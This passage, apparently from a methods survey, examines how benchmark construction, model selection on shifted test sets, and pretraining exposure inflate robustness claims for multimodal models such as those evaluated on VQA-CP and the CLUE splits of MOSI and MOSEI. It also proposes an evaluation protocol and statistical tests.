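Many researchers designed their methods around the known construction of VQA-CP, which rewards models for avoiding answers that were common in training. Suppose 90% of the training questions beginning "Is there" have the answer "yes", but only 10% of the test questions do. A model that always avoids the usual answer by saying "no" gets 90% of these test questions right without looking at the photograph. Some methods even relied on the question-type labels that Agrawal and colleagues had used to make the split. These methods would need considerable rework for a dataset whose spurious correlations involve something else, such as the objects shown.

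Nearly all researchers using VQA-CP chose their models on its shifted test set, because it has no official validation set. On an ordinary benchmark, this practice inflates scores somewhat, but settings that suit the test data also tend to suit the training data. On a shifted test, the best settings can be very different from those that suit the training data. Researchers can then exploit the reversal in answer frequencies by accident if, among twenty versions of a model, the one that scores highest happens to answer "no" to most "Is there" questions.

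The usual check of in-distribution performance did not reveal the damage. Researchers trained a second copy of their model on VQAv2 and reported that copy's score. VQAv2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that reverses answer frequencies turns a 90/10 split into 10/90 but leaves a 50/50 split unchanged. The second copy can therefore score well even if the copy trained on VQA-CP would do badly on new questions from its own training pool.

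### Baselines that should not work

The researchers built several simple baselines to show how far these practices can raise a score:

- Random answers: for each question, draw an answer according to how often it follows the same opening words in training.
- Inverted random answers: draw each answer with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its training frequency, so that rare answers become common.
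- Masked top answer: run BUTD, a standard model for this task, and forbid the answer it scores highest.
- Random-image penalty: train BUTD as usual, but also show it each question with a random image and penalise it for giving the original answer a high score.

The penalty has a weight λ, and the training loss is

loss = ordinary loss(question, right image) + λ · probability of the original answer(question, random image)

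A small λ makes the model less likely to answer without evidence from the image. A large λ mostly makes the model less likely to give whichever answer is common in training, because the penalty falls on that answer most often.

The table shows percent accuracy by question type. All models were trained on VQA-CP, and the in-distribution scores come from 8,000 questions held out from its training set.

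| Method | Yes/no, in-distribution | Yes/no, shifted | Number, in-distribution | Number, shifted | Other, in-distribution | Other, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 70.10 | 25.87 | 32.79 | 9.27 | 10.55 | 2.57 |
| Inverted random answers | 55.36 | 83.25 | 11.12 | 49.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| BUTD | 79.45 | 42.98 | 49.59 | 12.18 | 55.66 | 43.95 |
| BUTD, top answer masked | 44.12 | 82.44 | 25.00 | 27.63 | 20.85 | 22.26 |
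| BUTD, random-image penalty, λ = 5 | 70.66 | 75.06 | 43.06 | 24.30 | 53.40 | 45.99 |
| BUTD, random-image penalty, λ = 12 | 64.22 | 83.89 | 34.40 | 41.60 | 50.46 | 44.20 |
| Best earlier method for each type | | 72.78 | | 31.12 | | 47.24 |

Inverted random answers beat every earlier method on yes/no and number questions, although they use only the question's opening words and not the image. Masking BUTD's highest-scoring answer raises its overall score on the shifted test from 38.82% to 40.61%. The inversion can only produce answers that appeared in training with the same opening words, so its success also shows that VQA-CP does not separate its clusters completely.

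"Other" questions have too many possible answers for such tricks to work. With λ = 12, the penalty raises BUTD's accuracy by 41 points on yes/no questions and 29 on number questions, but by only 0.25 on "other" questions. The paper therefore recommends analysing only the "other" questions in VQA-CP.

The overall scores show what retraining hides:

| Method | In-distribution, same model | Shifted | Retrained and tested on VQAv2 |
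|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 64.73 | 38.82 | 59.93 |
| With penalty, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 59.22 |
| With penalty, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 57.24 |

With λ = 12, the model loses 10.5 points on held-out questions from its own training pool, but the retrained copy loses only 2.7. A reader who saw only the last two columns would think the penalty gained 16.6 points with almost no loss.

The researchers themselves followed the practice they criticise by reporting each trained model at the epoch (pass through the training data) where it scored highest on the VQA-CP test. This makes the trained models' scores somewhat too high. The main finding still holds because the random baselines have no epochs to choose from.

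### The same questions for CLUE

CLUE, the sentiment model that subtracts a text-only prediction, also depends on some knowledge of its test. Sun and colleagues built the shifted sets by changing the links between words and labels, and their method corrects only for text. It therefore uses the knowledge that text is the unreliable modality. This is less knowledge than reversing known answers requires, because CLUE uses no information about which words change or in which direction.

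A user of CLUE also has to know which test is running, because CLUE applies its subtraction, with strength τ, only on the shifted one. The reported fall from 84.62% to 78.34% for MAG-BERT with CLUE on MOSEI therefore compares two different prediction rules, whereas a gap in the strict sense requires the same model and the same rule on both tests. The paper gives neither the corrected score on the in-distribution test nor the uncorrected score on the shifted one. So we don't know how much the correction lowers the score on in-distribution clips, or how much of the gain on shifted clips comes from the subtraction rather than from training with an extra text branch.

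#### How strong the correction is

The correction strength τ matters a great deal. CLUE's predictions are logarithms, so for two classes the corrected model answers "negative" if

log(p_neg / p_pos) − τ · log(t_neg / t_pos) > 0

where p is the ordinary prediction and t is the text-only one. Suppose the text-only prediction for a clip is 80% negative and the ordinary prediction is 60% negative. The corrected answer changes to "positive" once τ exceeds 0.29. If the ordinary prediction is 90% negative, with the face and voice supporting the words, the answer still changes once τ exceeds 1.59. At that strength, CLUE begins to resemble the baseline that masks the top answer.

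Sun and colleagues searched τ from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.15, but do not say on which data. They write that they chose parameters on in-distribution validation data using the output of the multimodal model. That cannot be how they chose τ, because τ is used only in the subtraction and does not affect that output. They may have used the corrected prediction on the same validation data, or the shifted test. Anyone who compares a new method with CLUE should check the released code or choose τ again by a stated rule.

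Choosing settings by their test scores could inflate results noticeably on a test set as small as shifted MOSI. With 400 clips, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 points. If 20 equally good settings made independent errors, the highest score among them would be about 3.7 points above their true accuracy on average. Settings of one model mostly fail on the same clips, so the real inflation is smaller, but many of the gains reported on this set are only 2 or 3 points.

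#### One rule for both tests

A fair evaluation of CLUE would fix τ before running either test and apply the same formula to both. One candidate is τ = 1, which follows from CLUE's theory because the effect that Sun and colleagues want to keep is the total effect minus the direct effect of the text, with no extra factor. They could also choose τ on validation data by one of the rules below. Reporting the corrected and uncorrected scores on both tests would require no retraining, since a trained CLUE model already produces both predictions.

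Switching the correction on automatically would be harder because a deployed system would have to recognise shifted clips without their labels. The CLUE split changes how words relate to labels, so a clip in which someone praises a "movie" looks equally ordinary in both sets.

CLUE avoids retraining on MOSEI by running the same trained model on both tests. In the later comparisons between standard and shifted MOSI by Jiang and colleagues and by Mai and Han, each pair of scores comes from two separately trained models, because the standard split and the CLUE partition have different training sets. The sets that Sun and colleagues later built by removing test clips avoid this problem.

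### In-distribution validation data

The simplest safeguard is to choose every setting on data held out from the training pool. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* follows this principle in its benchmark, VQA-VS, which has 461,124 training questions, 32,723 in-distribution validation questions, an in-distribution test and nine shifted tests. The paper argues that information about the shifted data should stay unavailable until the final evaluation, so it objects even to GQA-OOD's separate shifted validation set. MMDG-Bench also uses held-out data from the training domains for selection.

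The rule used to select models can determine whether a method appears to work. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets under several selection rules. One dataset, Colored MNIST, contains handwritten digits whose colour is related to the label differently in each domain. With in-distribution validation, ordinary training scored 52.0% on this dataset and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features that stay reliable across domains, scored 51.8%. With selection on the test domain, ordinary training scored 58.5% and IRM scored 70.2%, so IRM's lead of almost 12 points depended entirely on using test data for selection.

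The main objection is that in-distribution validation may pick the wrong model, as it would with the one-word "movie" model from the earlier example.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) show in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this also happens with real data. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, they took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs, using ten random seeds. In nearly all the networks, longer training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy on the shifted data. They found similar trade-offs, to different extents, on four of five other datasets. The pattern disappeared when they kept only the models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. Researchers who discard every model with less than the best in-distribution score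 therefore cannot find such a trade-off.

It is hard to estimate how often this matters, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) points out that a shift harms selection only if it changes how the candidates rank. In five of six searches in *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the setting chosen on in-distribution data was not the best on at least one shifted test, though some of the losses were only 0.002 to 0.009 on an overlap score from 0 to 1. More training data may not help. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) reports that, with larger training sets, models chosen on in-distribution data can get worse under shift while still improving in-distribution.

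#### Allowing a small loss

The random-image penalty shows both the risk and a possible remedy. When the researchers trained and tested only on "other" questions, they obtained these scores:

| λ | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.14 | 45.96 |
| 1 | 58.19 | 46.60 |
| 2 | 57.52 | 47.85 |
| 3 | 57.60 | 47.79 |
| 4 | 56.89 | 47.95 |
| 12 | 53.27 | 46.20 |

Choosing λ by in-distribution validation would give λ = 0 and miss a gain of about 2 points on questions that are hard to game. A researcher could instead decide in advance to use the strongest correction that lowers the in-distribution score by at most 2 points. This rule gives λ = 3 and almost the whole gain, without using the shifted test. A limit of 1 point gives λ = 1 and a gain of only 0.6 points, so the researcher has to base the limit on the loss users can accept, not on trying several limits. The same rule could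 set CLUE's τ.

### A separate shifted validation set

A second option is to choose models using validation data that differ from both the training data and the shifted test. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) states the underlying assumption that models generalising well to the validation shift also generalise well to the test shift.

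Whether this holds depends on how the two shifts are related. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, offer a way to study this without collecting new data. They divide the validation set into groups and weight each group's accuracy by its share p of the training data, raised to a power α:

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

In the "movie" example, the word helps in 80% of clips and misleads in 20%. Setting α to 1, 0 and −1 then reproduces the random, balanced and reversed tests. The table compares the partly reliant model from that example with a second model that relies less on the word. The second model gets 82% of the helpful clips and 76% of the misleading ones right.

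| Validation score | Relies more on the word | Relies less on the word |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (as in training) | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| α = 0 (balanced) | 77.5 | 79.0 |
| α = −1 (reversed) | 67.0 | 77.2 |

Balanced validation picks the model that is better on the reversed test, but only because the researcher already knew which word to balance. Adding street noise to the validation clips would not use that knowledge, but it might still favour the first model. A validation shift that closely resembles the test shift is informative but reveals part of the test. An unrelated shift avoids this problem but may not help.

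*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) used, in some experiments, a validation environment whose spurious correlation lay between those of the training and test environments. Selecting models this way uses knowledge of which feature changes and in which direction. It can still be useful for studying a known risk, but the result does not show how the method performs under an unexpected shift.

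The evidence on such validation sets is mixed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each training domain in turn as validation data. Ordinary training averaged 63.8% accuracy on the test domains with this method and 67.0% with in-distribution validation, though Colored MNIST caused about four fifths of the difference. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), in-distribution validation usually chose better models than validation on one held-out combination of attributes, but its choices still differed from the best available by an average of 9.26% in accuracy. By contrast, *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a second film to the validation data raised the correlation with brain responses under shift, though only very slightly, from 0.2039 to 0.2085.

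For a deployed system, labelling some examples from the new setting may be the best option, and *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) develops a method for choosing which ones to label. In a benchmark, the researcher would have to take those examples from the shifted test set and report using them.

### No tuning

Researchers can also fix all settings in advance, for example at published defaults. This takes little compute and prevents them from searching for settings on the shifted test, but the original researchers may have chosen the defaults using a shifted test of their own. A default that suits one dataset can also fail on another.

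Shrestha and colleagues, for example, tested LFF, a method that gives more weight to training examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. With its published setting, γ = 0.7, LFF reached 86% on the rarest group in a set of celebrity photographs but did poorly on the other groups. Tuning showed that γ = 0.1 gave the best average over groups, so testing only the default would have made the method look worse than it is.

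Comparing an untuned method with a carefully tuned one is unfair, whichever of them is the baseline. Skipping tuning works best when theory supplies a setting's value, as with τ = 1 in CLUE, or when the researcher wants to know how well a method works with its default settings.

### A protocol

In-distribution validation is the best default because it needs no knowledge of the shift, and the other options can supplement it. The following steps work for re-split, balanced and borrowed test sets:

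1. Write down what the method may know about the shift, such as the modality, the feature or the new label frequencies. Give the methods it competes with the same information where they can use it.
2. Divide the training pool into training, in-distribution validation and in-distribution test parts, and keep all clips from one video in the same part. Put the shifted test set aside.
3. Before training, fix the selection rule, the number of settings to try and the rule for stopping. Include the correction strength and any in-distribution loss you will accept. Give the baseline the same number of trials.
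4. Choose all settings on the in-distribution validation data. If you also use a shifted validation set, describe how its shift relates to the test and report that result separately.
5. Freeze the model and one prediction rule, then run both on the in-distribution test and the shifted test. Do not retrain for either test or change the correction between them.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds. Report accuracy by class or question type, with the correction switched on and off.
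7. Run a baseline that cannot do the task, such as inverted random answers or a constant label. If it comes close to the new method on some type of question, leave that type out of the main comparison.
8. If you also want to know the best score the method could reach, select on the shifted test in a separate experiment, limit the number of tries and label the result clearly. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the difference between this score and the one from in-distribution selection to estimate how much test information could have leaked.

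## Deciding whether a gain carries over

A new method's gain over a baseline on the original test carries over if the method also beats the baseline on the shifted test, by more than chance would explain. Papers often emphasise instead that their method has the smallest gap between its scores on the two tests, which is a different and weaker claim.

### Bad models can have small gaps

Five invented models take the same two tests:

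| Model | In-distribution | Shifted | Gap | In-distribution gain | Shifted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84 | 74 | 10 | | |
| Weak model | 60 | 60 | 0 | −24 | −14 |
| Method A | 80 | 74 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| Method B | 87 | 78 | 9 | +3 | +4 |
| Method C | 88 | 76 | 12 | +4 | +2 |

The weak model recognises only the most strongly worded opinions and guesses the rest, so the shift costs it nothing. It has no gap and is nearly useless. Method A narrows the gap only by getting worse in-distribution, whereas method C widens it and still beats the baseline on both tests. The reason is simple arithmetic:

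change in gap = in-distribution gain − shifted gain

Many pairs of in-distribution and shifted gains give the same change in gap, so a paper should report both gains. The shifted gain shows whether the method helps in the new setting, and the in-distribution gain shows how much it raises or lowers performance in the old one.

Even a larger gain on the shifted test doesn't by itself show that a method deals with the shift. If the baseline makes 16% errors in-distribution and 26% under shift, a method that corrects a tenth of them on each test gains 1.6 points on the first and 2.6 on the second, simply because there are more errors to correct under shift. MMCI's results on MOSI look much like this. Its lead over ITHP grows from 1.1 to 2.0 points under shift, but only from 9% to 11% of ITHP's errors. CmIR's lead grows from 10% to 17% of the errors, which is better evidence of a specific effect,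 if the difference is not chance.

### Scores that rise together

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that in-distribution and shifted scores were strongly correlated on several image benchmarks, including satellite and wildlife photographs, across models with different architectures, settings, training times and amounts of training data. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for the hospital tissue images of Camelyon17. Where the correlation is strong, a general improvement to a model also raises its shifted score.

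*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), the comparison of 204 models by Taori and colleagues, therefore measures a model against this trend:

effective robustness = shifted score − β(in-distribution score)

Here β is the line through the scores of standard models, which are trained without special robustness techniques. The paper pairs this measure with relative robustness, which is the shifted gain, and requires a useful method to have both.

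In the invented example, if the line passes through the baseline and rises 1.5 points for every in-distribution point, Method B should score 78.5 on the shifted test. It scores 78, so its gain of 4 points is no more than we would expect from any model with the same in-distribution accuracy. The gain still helps users, but it is no reason to credit the method's technique. Method A is 6 points above the line and gains nothing. The weak model is furthest above the line, at 22 points, so a requirement for effective robustness alone is as easy to meet as one for a small gap.

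A straight line rarely fits over such a wide range, so researchers usually first transform both accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

#### A line for the CLUE split

The six uncorrected models on the CLUE split of MOSEI also lie near a line, with a correlation of 0.91 and a slope of 1.6. Adding CLUE raises the shifted scores of three of them by 2.7 to 3.8 points but leaves them only 0.2 to 1.2 points above the line. The rest of the gain is what the line predicts from their higher in-distribution scores. With six models, a prediction at that end of the line has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so their effective robustness could easily be zero.

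However, the line may be the wrong comparison for CLUE, because CLUE trains on classes and the six models do not. Without the loss for its text branch, MAG-BERT with CLUE falls 3.6 points below the line, and restoring that loss adds 4.0 points under shift. Dozens of models should therefore define the line, and they should share the new method's training recipe as far as possible, apart from the technique under test.

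A line is also useless when all in-distribution scores are near the ceiling. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tests 15 pretrained image models by training simple classifiers on their features to recognise white blood cells. In-distribution, all 15 had a macro-F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores) between 0.980 and 0.997. On the most shifted dataset, they ranged from 0.386 to 0.704, and the model with the best in-distribution score, DinoBloom-L, came tenth. In-distribution differences this small can't predict differences of 0.3 under shift, so only the shifted scores are informative here.

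### Averages that hide a reversal

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the better models in-distribution are also the better ones under shift, the benchmark hasn't shifted spurious correlations enough to test for them. The pattern, known as accuracy on the line, is therefore not evidence that spurious correlations do little harm. The paper's audit finds it in most leading datasets. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is valid only if the shifted data reverse the spurious correlation or weaken its signal enough.

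How large a shift is sufficient depends on the models. In the validation example, one model gets 95% of the clips right where "movie" helps and 60% where it misleads, while the other gets 82% and 76%. If the word helps in 60% of the test clips, down from 80% in training, the first model, which relies more on the word, still leads by 81.0% to 79.6%. The ranking changes only when the share falls below about 55%. A test set can therefore contain a real correlation shift and still give a higher score to the model that depends more on the shortcut.

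Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of existing shifted test sets where the relation runs the other way. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the in-distribution data (between 710 and 4,200 per dataset).
2. Record each model's in-distribution accuracy and which shifted examples it gets right.
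3. Choose a subset size S and give every shifted example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

   correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ · (S − sum of weights)²

4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The last step is essential because a search over thousands of examples will always find some that the better models happen to get wrong. The table shows the largest subsets for which the correlation was still below −0.3.

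| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments, text only) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects, another photo collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife, another camera site) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
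| PACS (objects in sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 on the whole set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. The other 23% of the images must therefore show a very strong positive relation to outweigh them. On PACS, by contrast, the average is representative of nearly the whole set.

The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero among the examples that most models got wrong, so the reversed subsets are not simply the hard examples. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used to select the subsets had different architectures from the models tested on them. Selecting the examples furthest from the training data in CLIP's feature space did not reveal the reversal. This is consistent with the weakness of the distance measures in *FRAMES-VQA*, which ignore how features relate to labels.

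The reversal is well supported, but its cause is less certain. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation negative. Differences in labelling between the hospital systems could also contribute, as with any borrowed dataset. Radiologists could test this by relabelling a few hundred of the selected X-rays by the training standard.

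Salaudeen and colleagues also discuss the objection that a correlation is not spurious if it helps on the new data as a whole. A clinic whose patients resemble the whole test set would do best with the model that has the highest average. They reply that the average can hide harm to particular groups, and the selected X-rays do contain a larger share of patients with certain pleural conditions (68% compared with 61%). This is a good reason to report groups separately, but a weaker one for using the selected subsets as new benchmarks, as they recommend. The examples in those subsets were chosen because a certain population of models fails on them, so the subsets may favour any method that merely makes different errors.

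Most builders of multimodal test sets can't train 700 models, but they can define groups before testing and report the gain in each. For example, one group could hold the clips where a feature predicts the right label, and another the clips where it predicts the wrong one. If a new method gains 4 points in the first group and loses 2 in the second, a positive average gain is weak evidence of robustness.

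### How much could be chance

For an accuracy p on n independent clips, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

The table compares this interval with published gains on negative/non-negative classification for the CLUE partition and on two-class accuracy for the CIDer partition. The clip counts come from Zhong and colleagues.

| Shifted test set | Clips | Typical accuracy | 95% interval | Gains from adding the correction |
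|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI, CLUE partition | 400 | 78% | ±4.1 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| MOSEI, CLUE partition | 1,715 | 77% | ±2.0 | 2.7 to 3.8 |
| MOSI, CIDer partition | 686 | 75% | ±3.2 | 2.4 and 3.7 |
| MOSEI, CIDer partition | 4,659 | 75% | ±1.2 | 2.2 and 5.5 |

On MOSI's 400 clips, the gains are about half the margin of error of a single score. The gains could still be real, because both models are tested on the same clips, and a clip that is hard for both affects both scores equally.

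#### Counting the clips that differ

McNemar's test uses this pairing. It ignores the clips that both models get right or both get wrong, and counts only

- b, the clips that only the new model gets right
- c, the clips that only the old model gets right

If only the first model is right on b of the n clips and only the second is right on c, the first model's gain is (b − c)/n. If the models were equally good, each of these b + c clips would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. For large counts, the difference is significant at the 5% level if (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84. For small counts, it's better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

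A gain of 2 points on 400 clips is a net gain of 8 clips, which can arise in very different ways:

| b | c | Probability of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2% |
| 24 | 16 | 27% |
| 44 | 36 | 43% |

A 2-point gain on this set falls below 5% only if the models differ on at most 12 clips, or 3% of the set. Two separately trained models probably differ on more, so the gain is weak evidence. On MOSEI's 1,715 clips, a 3-point gain is about 51 clips and falls below 5% if the models differ on fewer than about 680. Even with unrelated errors, the models would differ on only about 635, so this gain would pass, provided that the clips are independent.

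Papers rarely report b and c, and readers can't calculate them from two accuracies. They could if papers released each model's prediction for every clip, which takes almost no extra work.

McNemar's test compares two particular trained models, so it doesn't account for variation between random seeds. It also doesn't apply to scores such as F1. A paired bootstrap handles both problems. The researcher draws test examples at random with replacement, computes each method's score on the same draw, averaged over all its seeds, and records the difference. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives the confidence interval. To include the variation between training runs, the researcher also draws seeds at random. Sharma and Tapadiva used paired bootstraps over test images. The model RedDino scored 0.704 and DinoBloom-L scored 0.552, and the interval for the difference excluded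 zero.

A claim that the gain is larger under shift needs still more data, because it compares two uncertain gains. If CmIR and ITHP differ on a tenth of the clips, their gain has a standard error of about 1.6 points on the shifted MOSI set and 1.2 on the standard one. The difference between the gains then has a standard error of

√(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2.0 points

which is exactly the reported growth from 1.1 to 3.1. Chance would often produce a difference that large.

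### Clips from one speaker, rewordings of one question

All these calculations assume that examples are independent. Clips from one speaker share a face, an accent and a way of talking, so a model that misreads one of them will often misread the next. If m is the average number of clips per speaker and r is the correlation between the results for two clips of the same speaker, the number of clips is effectively divided by

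1 + (m − 1) · r

Sun and colleagues list 12 videos for the shifted MOSI test. If all 400 clips come from these, there are about 33 per video. Even a small correlation of 0.05 between clips from the same video then reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 2.6, to about 150 clips, and widens the interval from ±4.1 to ±6.6 points.

When two models are compared, the correlation that matters is between the changes in their results on clips from the same video. A new method may fix a dozen clips of one mumbling speaker, and McNemar's test would count these as twelve separate successes. With only 12 videos, an exact alternative is easy to run. The researcher computes b − c for each video, then totals these differences under all 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations of reversed and unreversed signs. The share of combinations with a total at least as far from zero as the observed total replaces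 the coin-toss probability. With more videos, the researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples whole videos instead of clips.

The raw question count in MUSIC-AVQA-R is misleading because many questions are rewordings of the same original. For an accuracy of 67% on 211,572 reworded questions, the formula gives an interval of ±0.2 points. If a model always got either all rewordings of a question right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size would be the 9,129 original questions, and the interval would be ±1.0 points. The correct width is between these two, but the original questions also share videos, so the researcher should draw whole videos with all their questions and rewordings.

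### Single-modality baselines

A gain can be real and carry over without coming from the modality that the new method is supposed to use better. Training the old and the new method on each modality alone, and running them on both tests, helps to find its source. These are invented scores for a method meant to make better use of voice and face:

| Inputs | Old, in-distribution | New, in-distribution | Old, shifted | New, shifted |
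|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, audio and video | 82 | 84 | 74 | 78 |
| Text only | 79 | 81 | 65 | 70 |

The full model gains 4 points under shift, but its text-only version gains 5, so the advantage of having sound and video shrinks from 9 points to 8. The gain therefore probably comes from better text processing, for example through a newer language model.

Text-only scores also help evaluate the test set itself. If a text-only model does nearly as well as the full model on the shifted set, as the reward models did within each preference dataset, the set is a weak test of whether a model uses images. A large drop in one modality's score, such as the text branch's fall of almost 15 points on the CLUE split, shows which modality shifted. The evaluation also needs audio-only and video-only baselines, because a shift may change only the pictures and leave the words just as informative.

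Each baseline must be trained and tuned separately. Blanking an input of a trained model takes less work, but the score can fall both because information is missing and because the model was not trained on blank inputs.

For large pretrained models, blanking an input is often the only option, and the result is harder to interpret. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) points out that a model whose pretraining data included a benchmark scores higher from a single input, so it does depend less on the withheld input. A high text-only score may therefore mean either that the answers can be guessed from the questions or that the model has memorized them.

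A low text-only score doesn't rule out that a model was trained on the test questions. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained vision-language models on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require the image. LLaVA-v1.5-7B's text-only accuracy rose from 19.4% before this training to 26.9% after two passes through the questions, then fell to 8.7% after three, although its accuracy with the images had risen from 37.8% to 50.7%. A multiple-choice score of 8.7% is so far below chance that the model probably often failed to give a valid option.

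### Models pretrained on web data

When a model is pretrained on web data, people outside the developer may not know what counts as in-distribution, and exposure to a shifted domain during pretraining can change scores on it far more than most methods do. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this exposure by training CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images. One set contained only natural images, mostly photographs. Another was a random web sample, an estimated 8% to 14% of which were renditions, such as drawings and paintings. In a third, 13 million renditions replaced natural images.

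| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million renditions mixed in | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The amount of data and the training method are the same in every row. Training on renditions more than doubles accuracy on them, so most of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions comes from having seen them in training. Removing copies of the test images would not have prevented this. Researchers had removed images highly similar to the test sets from an earlier training set, and it still contained at least 11 million renditions.

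Exposure also affects effective robustness. In the same experiments, when tested on renditions, models trained only on natural images were much closer to the line for ordinary image classifiers than models trained on web samples were. A model can therefore be above the line because its training data resembled the test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows that two in-distribution tests can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same models, and proposes using one in-distribution test for each training source. This works when the training datasets are public, but not when the training mixture is secret.

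Exposure doesn't guarantee a high score, however. Sharma and Tapadiva found that all three of their shifted datasets had been in DinoBloom's pretraining data, yet the largest DinoBloom model came tenth on one of them. The only dataset DinoBloom had not trained on was their in-distribution dataset, so they could not separate the effect of exposure from the difficulty of each dataset.

#### Gains on what pretraining had not taught

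In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) describe a method that does not require the pretraining data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP matches each test image to the name of its correct class. They discarded the images with the lowest scores, many of which were mislabeled, and those with the highest, which often contained the answer as text. They then split the remaining images at a similarity of 0.21 and tested fine-tuned models on both parts, averaging the results over five datasets.

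| Method | Well learned in pretraining | Poorly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood and MIRO both keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, and MPA averages the weights from different points in training. CLIPood's lead over the older combination of MIRO and MPA disappears on the poorly learned images. Those images are inherently harder, since even the upper bound, a model trained on the test domain, loses 15 points on them. But CLIPood loses nearly 28, so its gap to the upper bound grows from 6 to 19 points.

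Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretraining instead of learning new general features. Their results partly support this. CLIPood gains 13.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the well-learned images and 10.1 on the others, so most of the gain carries over. Splitting the images this way can still identify a method whose only advantage is preserving what the model already knew.

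#### Exposure to the benchmark itself

Training on the test questions has a different effect. Park and colleagues altered the benchmark's images so that the correct answer changed, for instance by putting a different number on a speed-limit sign, and kept only questions with a clear answer. They compared models before and after training on the original questions.

| Model | Original images | Altered images |
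|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after three passes | 99.0 | 56.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, before | 37.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, after three passes | 50.7 | 37.0 |

Training on the exact questions three times raised the original scores by 37 and 13 points and lowered the altered ones by 22 and 32. A developer who looked only at the original benchmark would have concluded that the models had improved a lot. A benchmark that occurs once among billions of web pages would probably have a smaller effect. The altered images are also easier for models that have not trained on the questions, so the gap between original and altered scores is hard to interpret without such a model for comparison.

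#### What "shifted" can still mean

For a pretrained model, a builder can still show that a test is shifted relative to the fine-tuning data. The claim is then about what fine-tuning adds, so the old and new methods must start from the same pretrained weights, and the report should include the score before fine-tuning. Otherwise, a gain may come from a starting model that had already seen more data like the test. Whether a test is shifted depends on what the model was trained on, as the reversed subsets of Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate. For vision-language models that had no training on the in-distribution sets, the correlation between in-distribution and shifted scores was positive on all five image datasets reported, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The in-distribution and shifted images may have been equally new to these models, or equally familiar.

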